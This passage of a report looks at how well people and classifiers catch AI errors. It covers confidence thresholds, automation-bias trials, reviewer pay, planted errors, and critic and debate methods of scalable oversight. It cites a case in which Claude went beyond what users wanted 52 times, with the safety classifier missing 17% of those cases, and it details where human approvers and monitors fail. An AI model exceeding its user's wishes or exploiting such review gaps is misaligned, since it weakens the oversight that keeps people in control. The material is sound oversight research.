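| GPT-5.4's stated confidence | 50% | 62% | $4,400 |
| Sonnet 5's stated confidence | 50% | 70% | $4,000 |
| Alves and Vermeersch's classifier | 35% | 83% | $2,600 |
| The office's assumption | 20% | 80% | $2,000 |

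The middle three rows use rankings from tasks on which the AI was wrong about 19% to 27% of the time. Nobody knows whether the same scores would rank outputs as well when only one in 200 is wrong, so the office would have to measure this on its own forms.

### Asking for citations, confidence and a second look

If a tool gives no confidence score, reviewers can't sort its outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. In tests on financial documents, Ahuja calculated what share of the output a person would have to check, starting with the least confident items, to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. For tools that simply did the task, the share was 100%, because there was no confidence score on which to set a threshold. When Ahuja told the AI to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence and decline when the document gave no answer, the share fell to 49%. Accuracy didn't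 improve (it was 94.8%, against 96.2% for the plain version), so the reduction came from being able to sort the items.

In a third version, the AI also reread its output against the source and corrected it, a step called self-verification. This nearly doubled the time per task, from 12 seconds to 22, and reduced the share sent for review only to 44%. The 1% limit held in 16 of 20 test set-ups. Ahuja describes this version as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but the version without self-verification held it in 17 of 20, only one more.

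Part of the apparent saving probably came from letting too many errors through. With the self-verified version, people would have reviewed 44% of outputs. Ahuja calculated that they would have needed to review at least 47%, even if they had chosen the threshold after seeing the errors.

Thresholds chosen with hindsight usually understate how many outputs people need to check. For the version with citations and stated confidence, hindsight gives 40% instead of 49%. For the plain tools it gives 38%, though a reviewer would have had no way to identify those outputs. An office should therefore choose its threshold on one set of checked outputs and test it on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors, and that a system with no acceptable threshold hasn't qualified to work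 unreviewed. Adding a margin also helps. Among Chatrath and colleagues' policies, 95% passed on new cases with the 5-point margin, but only 46% did without it.

Self-verification can also supply the confidence score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each model whether its answer was true. Phalod used the probability the model assigned to "True" as the score and compared it with scores based on the probability the model originally assigned to its answer, which don't require a second pass.

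Self-verification helped some models a great deal on a set of difficult science questions. For Qwen-7B, it raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.89, and raised coverage from under 1% to 46% with at most 10% of accepted answers wrong. But the lower figures came from a weak baseline, which averages the probability over the length of the answer. Adding up the log-probabilities without averaging gave 33% coverage at the same error limit, and fewer errors than self-verification when the model accepted 80% of answers.

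The second look sometimes made the scores worse. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the AUC for one model, TinyLlama, fell from 0.56 to 0.36, meaning it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Phalod suggests, only as an interpretation, that a model can notice shaky reasoning but will repeat a false belief when asked about it again. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and all the questions were multiple-choice, so the study gives little idea of how well a current system would check its own memo. It does suggest that, before paying for a second pass, people should compare it with the best score already available.

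### Guaranteed error limits and changed inputs

Conformal methods can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee that the error rate stays within a target. The office first has people check a random batch of outputs, called a calibration set. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration outputs that it would have accepted and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It then uses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the error rate among accepted outputs will be within the target. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, though the office may then be able to accept very few outputs. It requires exchangeability,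 meaning that shuffling the new outputs together with the calibration outputs would change none of the probabilities.

A redesigned form or a new AI model breaks that assumption, and an ordinary change in the mix of work can too. Salem and colleagues set thresholds for three small language models, then changed the mix of question types. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for groups of questions, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a second benchmark, one of them answered no questions.

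Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average across all cases. Singh and colleagues tested a related method that gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. They used 15 datasets in which one class is rarer than the other and usually more costly to miss, such as fraudulent payments or failing truck parts. The method could meet its overall target while including the right label for fewer than 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised that share by an average of 62 percentage points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also proposes a threshold for each class, because Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

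The office also has to decide which error rate to limit. In the example with form extractions, only 0.125% of the accepted outputs are wrong, but a fifth of all errors escape. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) limits the share of errors that escape. An automated judge votes eight times on whether an AI response is safe, and people review enough of the doubtful responses that no more than a set share of the unsafe ones should escape. On one of the two test sets, two of the methods slightly exceeded the limit.

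### Confident errors

Selective prediction misses errors that have high confidence scores. If a form has two dates and the AI copies the wrong one, the confidence score may still be high because the print was easy to read.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures this problem in questions about financial documents. When people reviewed the 20% of answers with the lowest scores based on the AI's output, they caught 7% to 25% of the errors that the models had made confidently. Reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 20% of them, so some of these scores were worse than chance for this kind of error. With scores based on the models' internal states, people caught 26% to 40%, which is better but still leaves most of the confident errors uncaught.

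An office that checks only outputs with low confidence scores will miss any errors in the rest. Because every error it finds has a low score, the score can seem more reliable than it is. To estimate how many errors are in the outputs accepted without review, someone has to check a random sample of those too.

### Likely errors and costly errors

Chow's rule in its simplest form assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose one payment change affects $200 and has a 5% chance of being wrong, while another affects $100,000 and has a 1% chance. If an error loses the whole amount, the expected losses are $10 and $1,000. A $15 check is worth doing only for the second change, but sorting by confidence would put the first one ahead of it. Franc and colleagues avoid this mistake by applying their threshold to the expected loss, which is the likelihood of an error multiplied by its severity. The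 office can often estimate severity without AI, for example from the size of the payment.

The value of checking an output also depends on whether the reviewer can fix the error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank outputs by the chance of error times the ease of repair times the impact, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of which they had deliberately made wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by likelihood of error alone found almost as many wrong answers as their method, but a reviewer could correct only about 43 of them directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 using their method.

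Despite this gain, the errors left unreviewed under Park and colleagues' ranking were worse when weighted by severity, because it put wrong numbers, which are easier to correct, ahead of distorted conclusions. Their main measure also doesn't credit a reviewer for stopping an error they can't repair. In the payment stream, a reviewer who can't find the right account number can still hold the payment, which prevents most of the loss. Ease of repair should therefore count for much less there than in their test.

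Some harms have no agreed monetary value to use in these formulas. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that a routing system should weigh an error's consequences along with its probability when it can price them, and should set a hard limit on the probability of consequences it can't price. A benefits agency could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, then look for the cheapest review policy that stays within it. If no review threshold keeps the rate within that limit, people have to review every refusal, or the agency has to stop using the AI for those decisions.

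## How reliably human reviewers catch AI errors

Real reviewers overlook some errors, so a check saves only p × d × L on average, where d is the detection rate. They also reject some work that was right. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and G the cost of each wrongful rejection, such as the delay to a payment. A check is then worth doing when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

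Ignoring wrongful rejections, a check saves more than it costs only if the reviewer catches more than a fraction c / (p × L) of the errors. The last two columns show what the office would gain or lose each week by checking a whole stream.

| Stream | Detection rate at which checking breaks even | Weekly gain if d is 80% | Weekly gain if d is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | Above 100% | −$5,600 | −$5,900 |
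| B. Form extractions | 100% | −$1,000 | −$4,000 |
| C. Payment changes | 7.5% | $29,000 | $5,000 |
| D. Regulatory memos | 4.5% | $151,000 | $31,000 |

Even a poor reviewer is worth paying for in the last two streams. But at a detection rate of 20%, the payment-change errors that reviewers miss still cost the office $32,000 a week, so review alone doesn't make that stream safe. Checking all the form extractions breaks even only with a perfect reviewer, so it loses money with an imperfect one. The 1,000 extractions with the lowest confidence scores are still worth checking if the reviewer catches more than a quarter of their errors.

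Wrongful rejections matter most when errors are rare, because nearly everything the reviewer sees is correct. Suppose a reviewer of the 5,000 form extractions catches 20 of the 25 errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, or about 50. If a rejection only sends the form to a colleague for a $2 second look, the wrongful rejections add about $100 a week. If the reviewer instead replaces each of those correct values with a wrong one, the check adds about 50 errors while removing only 20.

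### Automation bias, low effort and lack of skill

The EU AI Act warns of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias also involves discounting information that contradicts the machine. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, a reviewer makes an omission error by approving a memo that leaves out an exception the reviewer knew about.

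A reviewer can also miss an error without any such bias, through lack of skill or effort. Someone who has never heard of the exception won't notice that it is missing, and better pay won't change that. Someone who knows the rules well may still skim the memo because memos are usually fine and time is short, and training won't make them read it carefully.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by recording what people think before they see the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts the cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Lack of skill can't easily explain this switch, since the person already had the right answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) recorded initial answers in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias,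 and Equity*, where 50 US physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsidered after reading GPT-4's advice. Most experiments show people the AI's answer from the start, so their results mix the three causes.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. In the main set of 40 mammograms, they deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

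*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments like this one as suggesting an effect, not proving one. The radiologists were not treating patients, and a real screening system that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long. The figures also compare mammograms given correct suggestions with others given wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion.

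*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer randomised trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers offered one group error-free ChatGPT recommendations and the other group recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did.

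The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the cases had errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. Some of the gap is help that the second group never got, because a physician who sensibly ignored the flawed advice would still have scored lower than one who had good advice to follow. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap this explains. It also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

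### An experiment that varied effort and pay

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a much larger experiment that varied several possible causes separately. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly copied from it, and participants had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that a language model had made on the same material.

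Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object in general, whether or not the figure was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only the drop in corrections.

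How many errors participants caught depended heavily on the skill required. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission, even though the rules were on the screen throughout. Recognizing that one figure was correct took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it.

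Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. Perhaps people were already trying as hard as they could, or the bonus was too small. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible participant for ten tables, so the result is weak evidence of what a substantial reward would do.

Participants' attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographics did. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptical people were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong had no effect on how people handled the next seven. If that is typical, much of people's trust in AI comes from attitudes they already hold, and a few early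 mistakes don't change it.

### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. In "auto mode", an AI classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two approaches. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify the new default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

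A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

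The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and the project wasn't real. People protecting their own files might well do better. But the conditions were otherwise fairly favourable for catching errors, since the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. That figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, including matters of taste. Still, the difference suggests that users can review carefully but stop doing so after many permission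 prompts.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found something similar when they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers did part of their oversight before the agent wrote any code, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. They found the finished code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. According to the researchers, the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

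In Anthropic's experiment, combining the testers with the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

None of this shows that a careful person is worse than the classifier. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

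### Evidence that reviewers do better

Several studies found reviewers more reliable, especially experts doing their own work. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts reviewed suggested labels for passages of text. They accepted more than 99% of correct suggestions, and the median expert accepted only 17% of wrong labels, though this rate varied widely among experts. They did worse when a suggestion covered the wrong words, keeping 33% of those suggestions on average in one version of the task.

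*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias had used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when domain experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly, so what looked like bias may often have been low effort. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is an exception, although its cases were fictitious.

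Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in real clinics. In their randomised trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, a chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote a report, with a preliminary diagnosis, for the specialist they were about to see. If specialists had been copying the chatbot's text, their notes on these patients should have differed from the notes on patients who hadn't used it, but a classifier trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance.

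This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the specialists would have caught a mistake. The trial didn't include deliberately wrong reports, and comparing whole sets of notes would probably miss an occasional copied error. The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report, so some may not have been influenced enough to be misled.

People can also make good use of AI overall while missing some of its errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, with no loss of specificity. Reviewers sometimes also fail to use correct AI advice. In another trial Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, but physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of physicians without it.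 Those with access must have rejected or never asked for much correct advice.

The next table applies some of these detection rates to the office's payment changes. The tasks behind those rates differ too much from the office's for the table to be a forecast, but it shows how much the results depend on d.

| Reviewers and errors | Detection rate | Weekly gain from checking payment changes |
|---|---|---|
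| Domain experts, wrong labels (median) | 83% | $30,200 |
| Online participants, typing mistakes | 82% | $29,800 |
| Online participants, errors about the rules | 31% | $9,400 |
| Paid testers, early in a session | 17% | $3,800 |
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −$1,000 |

In the last row, the reviewer's time costs more than the errors caught would have. An office that measured its reviewers only at the start of the day would miss this.

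### Why rare errors make vigilance expensive

Reviewers may skim because their pay gives them little reason to read carefully. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon explain that an employer usually can't see how carefully someone reads, so it has to reward results. But when the AI is nearly always right, the results are nearly always good even if nobody reads the output.

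Suppose a careful check of a payment change takes $3 worth of extra effort compared with clicking "approve", and catches 90% of errors. The office can't observe the effort, so it pays the reviewer a bonus for each payment that turns out to be right. With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who clicks through earns the bonus 98% of the time, and a careful one earns it 99.8% of the time. Because care raises the chance of a bonus by only 1.8 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $3 / 0.018, or about $167, to make up for the extra effort.

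The office would pay this bonus on almost every payment change, about $33,000 a week in total, to prevent losses of $36,000. If the AI improved so that only 0.2% of the changes were wrong, the bonus would have to rise to $1,667 and the weekly total to about $333,000, while the losses prevented would fall to $3,600. The office can't recover the money by fining the reviewer for missed errors, because pay in the model can't fall below zero.

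Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, sustaining a given level of effort requires expected pay to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They then allow any rule that rewards accuracy, including prizes for a perfect month or checks on a random subset. Required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 2% to 0.2%, 1/p rises tenfold but its logarithm rises only 1.6-fold. The proof doesn't show that a scheme this cheap exists, but it doesn't rule out schemes much less expensive than the simple bonus.

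This result does not cover a bonus paid only for confirmed catches, because that bonus depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final answer was right. In the example, the office would pay $167 for each error caught. At an error rate of 2%, a careful reviewer catches one error in about every 56 payment changes, so the average cost is $3 per change. At 0.2%, the bonus must again be $1,667, but the average cost is still $3. A reviewer of 200 changes a week would then wait nearly three weeks for each bonus, and someone who dislikes risk will value that at less than $3 a change. Reviewers would also have a strong reason to report doubtful errors, which raises f.

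In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a rational firm might instead delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, since people then know where to look. Sorting outputs by confidence also shows people where to look. In the office's low-confidence form extractions, 2% are wrong instead of 0.5%, so the bonus needed to sustain careful work there is a quarter as large.

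Experience may not correct a reviewer who trusts the AI too much or too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. For example, a reviewer who always overrides the AI on a certain kind of case may never see how its answer would have turned out.

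### How a small difference in skill can end checking

A reviewer's skill also affects their effort, because checking is less worthwhile for someone who is bad at it. Suppose checking a regulatory memo properly takes $20 worth of effort, and a missed error costs the reviewer $200 in embarrassment. If d is the chance that the check catches an error, and 20% of memos are wrong, the check is worth 0.2 × d × $200 = $40 × d to the reviewer. It is worth the effort only if d is above 50%.

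A reviewer who would catch 51% of errors therefore checks, and 9.8% of memos go out wrong, while one who would catch 49% doesn't check, and 20% go out wrong. Both know exactly how reliable the AI is, and neither is biased in its favour. The office would want both to check, because an error costs it $20,000 and even a 5% detection rate justifies the reviewer's time. A legal duty to appoint an overseer wouldn't change the reviewers' decisions unless it also changed what the overseer stands to lose from an error.

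Huang and colleagues' *Delegation and Verification Under AI* develops this idea into a fuller model. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and skip the check. The best choice depends on how costly the work is for the worker and how well the worker can find the AI's errors. In the earlier illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution.

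Doing the task by hand raises the worker's success rate by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units of effort. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore do the task by hand if it takes 1.39 units and hand it to the AI unchecked if it takes 1.41, and this small difference in effort lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. A worker who is good at checking, and for whom the task takes the same effort, would also hand it over but would catch enough of the AI's errors to do slightly better than by hand.

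The change from unchecked to checked delegation is less abrupt in this illustration because the worker can check a little. If the work costs 2 units by hand, a worker with a checking skill below 0.17 on the model's scale doesn't check at all. Above that threshold, checking rises steeply from zero. The worker's best choice is to check enough to catch 25% of the errors at a skill of 0.3, and 42% at 0.5. In the memo example, a check was all or nothing, so checking jumped at the threshold. Huang and colleagues also find less smooth behaviour when they relax their assumptions about the returns to checking.

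In this model, a better AI can make the results worse. One example is a worker who is poor at checking and for whom doing the task by hand costs 1 unit. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, handing the task over unchecked becomes the better choice for the worker, and the success rate falls to 70%. It returns to 75% only when the AI reaches 75%.

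Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays to show how the model's quantities could be estimated from real data, not to test the model. Alone, the clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's output in view, the clinician got all the findings right in 15 cases and took about a third less time. In the model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on the difference between 14 cases and 15, so it is almost no evidence of how reliably this clinician catches AI errors, let alone how reliably others do.

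### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is for reviewers to form their own view before considering the AI's. In Sánchez's description of well-judged reliance, clinicians first work out their own hypotheses, then treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. The proposal is conceptual, and Sánchez doesn't claim that it improves patients' outcomes.

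The proposal has a clear advantage for work with a definite answer. If a reviewer finds the supplier's account number independently and types it in, software can compare it with the AI's entry, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot the error. An error escapes only if both made the same mistake or the reviewer switches to the AI's wrong answer when the two disagree. Reviewers do sometimes switch, and the measure of automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions* counts those cases. The same study cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their first diagnosis after conflicting advice. An office could have a second person settle disagreements, so that the first reviewer can't resolve one alone by accepting the AI's version.

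The other drawback is cost, because deciding first can mean doing the whole job. If writing a memo independently takes six hours and checking one takes three, deciding first costs an extra $180. When 20% of memos contain an error and each error costs $20,000, the extra work pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by more than 4.5 percentage points, which seems quite likely. For form extractions, doing the work twice would cost more than the errors do. Reviewers can reduce the cost by deciding first only on the point that matters most, such as the account number in a payment change.

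### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The employer plants wrong AI outputs in a small share of the work and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for looking carefully then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes.

With the earlier numbers, a careful check costs the reviewer $3 of effort and catches 90% of errors. If the office plants errors in 5% of the payment changes, the bonus must be at least $3 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about $67. The average cost is $3 per change, as with confirmed catches, but the required bonus is the same whether the AI is wrong 2% of the time or 0.002%. The reviewer also earns a bonus about every 22 changes, instead of waiting for weeks. The 200 weekly changes would include ten planted errors, and the office would need a reliable way to remove any that the reviewer missed before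 it paid anyone.

Planted errors also measure the detection rate, d, which the office otherwise has no easy way to know. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, d is about 80%, but only for errors like those. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of typing mistakes but only 31% of errors about the rules. An office that planted only swapped digits would conclude that its reviewers were good, and would also train them to look for swapped digits. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. A reviewer can't recognise these as planted without doing the check, but they include only errors that somebody once caught.

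The evidence so far is theoretical. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with survey and protein data, their method reached the same statistical precision for 70% to 80% less money, but the reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes. The theory also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and how their effort affects detection. The paid testers in Anthropic's study each faced one planted command, with no bonus or warning, so their results don't show how people would behave if they knew that errors were regularly planted in their work.

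### Changing the pay and the task

An institution could pay reviewers for checking rather than for results. In Huang and colleagues' model, a reward for observable verification leads more workers to check and reduces the number whose results get worse with AI. However, the institution would need to observe something that reflects real attention. Time seems a poor measure, because Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a right one, and their average time was the same whether they answered correctly or not. Paying for something hard to produce without looking, such as a note of where the account number appears in the supplier's records, would be better.

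How easy it should be for reviewers to object depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless objection. People who had to supply the right answer objected less often, whether the figure they were checking was right or wrong. For payment changes, where a missed error costs $10,000 and a needless delay perhaps $100, the office should let a reviewer hold a payment with one click and leave the correction to someone else. For form extractions, where almost all the entries are right and a mistaken correction does as much harm as the original error, it makes sense to ask the reviewer for the correct value and where it appears on the form.

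Asking people to review less may also help. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. The people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. If fatigue explains most of it, each unnecessary prompt not only takes time but also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next real error. At the testers' rates, a $15 check of a payment change would prevent $34 of losses on average early in a session and $10 late in one.

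## Using AI to make checking cheaper

On average, a check of a regulatory memo saves the office p × d × L − c, where p is the chance that the memo is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of the check. One memo in five is wrong and an error costs $20,000, so each extra percentage point on the detection rate is worth $40 a memo. Halving the three-hour check is worth $90. A tool that halves the checking time but makes reviewers miss three more of every hundred errors loses money, because the missed errors cost $120 a memo. For form extractions, a percentage point of detection is worth only a cent and a check costs a dollar, so a much faster check could be worth having even if reviewers missed a little more.

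AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well or cheaply on their own, usually with help from other AI. These methods are meant to lower c, raise d, or both. Much of the research is about supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but a reviewer checking a long memo on an unfamiliar rule already faces a mild version of the problem.

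Suppose an AI writes a 40-page memo concluding that an office doesn't have to report its supplier payments to a regulator, because the rules exempt payments under $1,000. The memo doesn't mention that the exemption excludes payments abroad, and a third of the office's suppliers are abroad.

### A critic that points to suspected faults

The office can give the memo and the rules to a second model, the critic, and ask it to list suspected faults. Each entry contains a quoted passage, a description of what may be wrong with it and the evidence. The reviewer then decides which entries are right. If an entry puts the sentence about the exemption next to the paragraph that excludes payments abroad, the reviewer can take five minutes to confirm a fault that might have taken two hours to find.

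A critic's list helps only if the faults are easier to confirm than to find, and if it includes the serious ones without burying them among minor ones. Checking thirty entries at five minutes each takes 150 minutes, nearly as long as the original check. A reviewer who reads only the list also can't catch errors the critic missed. If the critic lists 70% of the errors and the reviewer accepts 90% of those, d is 63%, however good the reviewer would have been alone.

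*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites an early success from 2022, when AI assistance helped people find more flaws in summaries. More recent experiments suggest that much depends on what the AI shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An AI critic for the memos should probably show the reviewer the excluding paragraph but not the critic's confidence.

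Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, though their AI proposed answers instead of faults. They took 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong, the errors that reviewers are hired to catch.

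Helping people search for evidence may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's long answers online. Half of the participants also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the answers. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### A debate before a human judge

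A debate requires someone to first turn the memo into a question with two possible answers, such as whether the office must report its payments abroad. One model argues that it must and another that it need not. They write opening arguments at the same time, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of rounds. The reviewer reads the exchange and decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the example, the model on the wrong side has to explain away the excluding paragraph once its opponent has quoted it.

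The premise has to hold for the particular judge, who may find a fluent false argument more persuasive than a clumsy true one. The debaters also need to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they can't help. And if neither debater knows about the exclusion, the debate won't reveal it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people, using questions about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about. In the debate group, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was true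 in some cases and false in others. Accuracy in that group did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's improvement looks larger than it is. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and this group's first answers were worse than chance. A debate that only confused people would have moved them towards 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from 50% with confidence. But another group, who read a debate before discussing it among themselves, went from 52.0% to 63.0%, so debate probably helps somewhat. The discussion afterwards added nothing. Combining several people's separate answers, with more weight on the confident ones, gave the best result, 65.3%.

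These judges had no expertise and read about 600 words, which takes around three minutes. A reviewer who knows the rules should do better. But 65% accuracy on questions with two possible answers is far below what the office would need to give up a three-hour check on a $20,000 risk. Recchia and colleagues found that when people read AI arguments for both answers before talking to the AI, they were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, though not overall.

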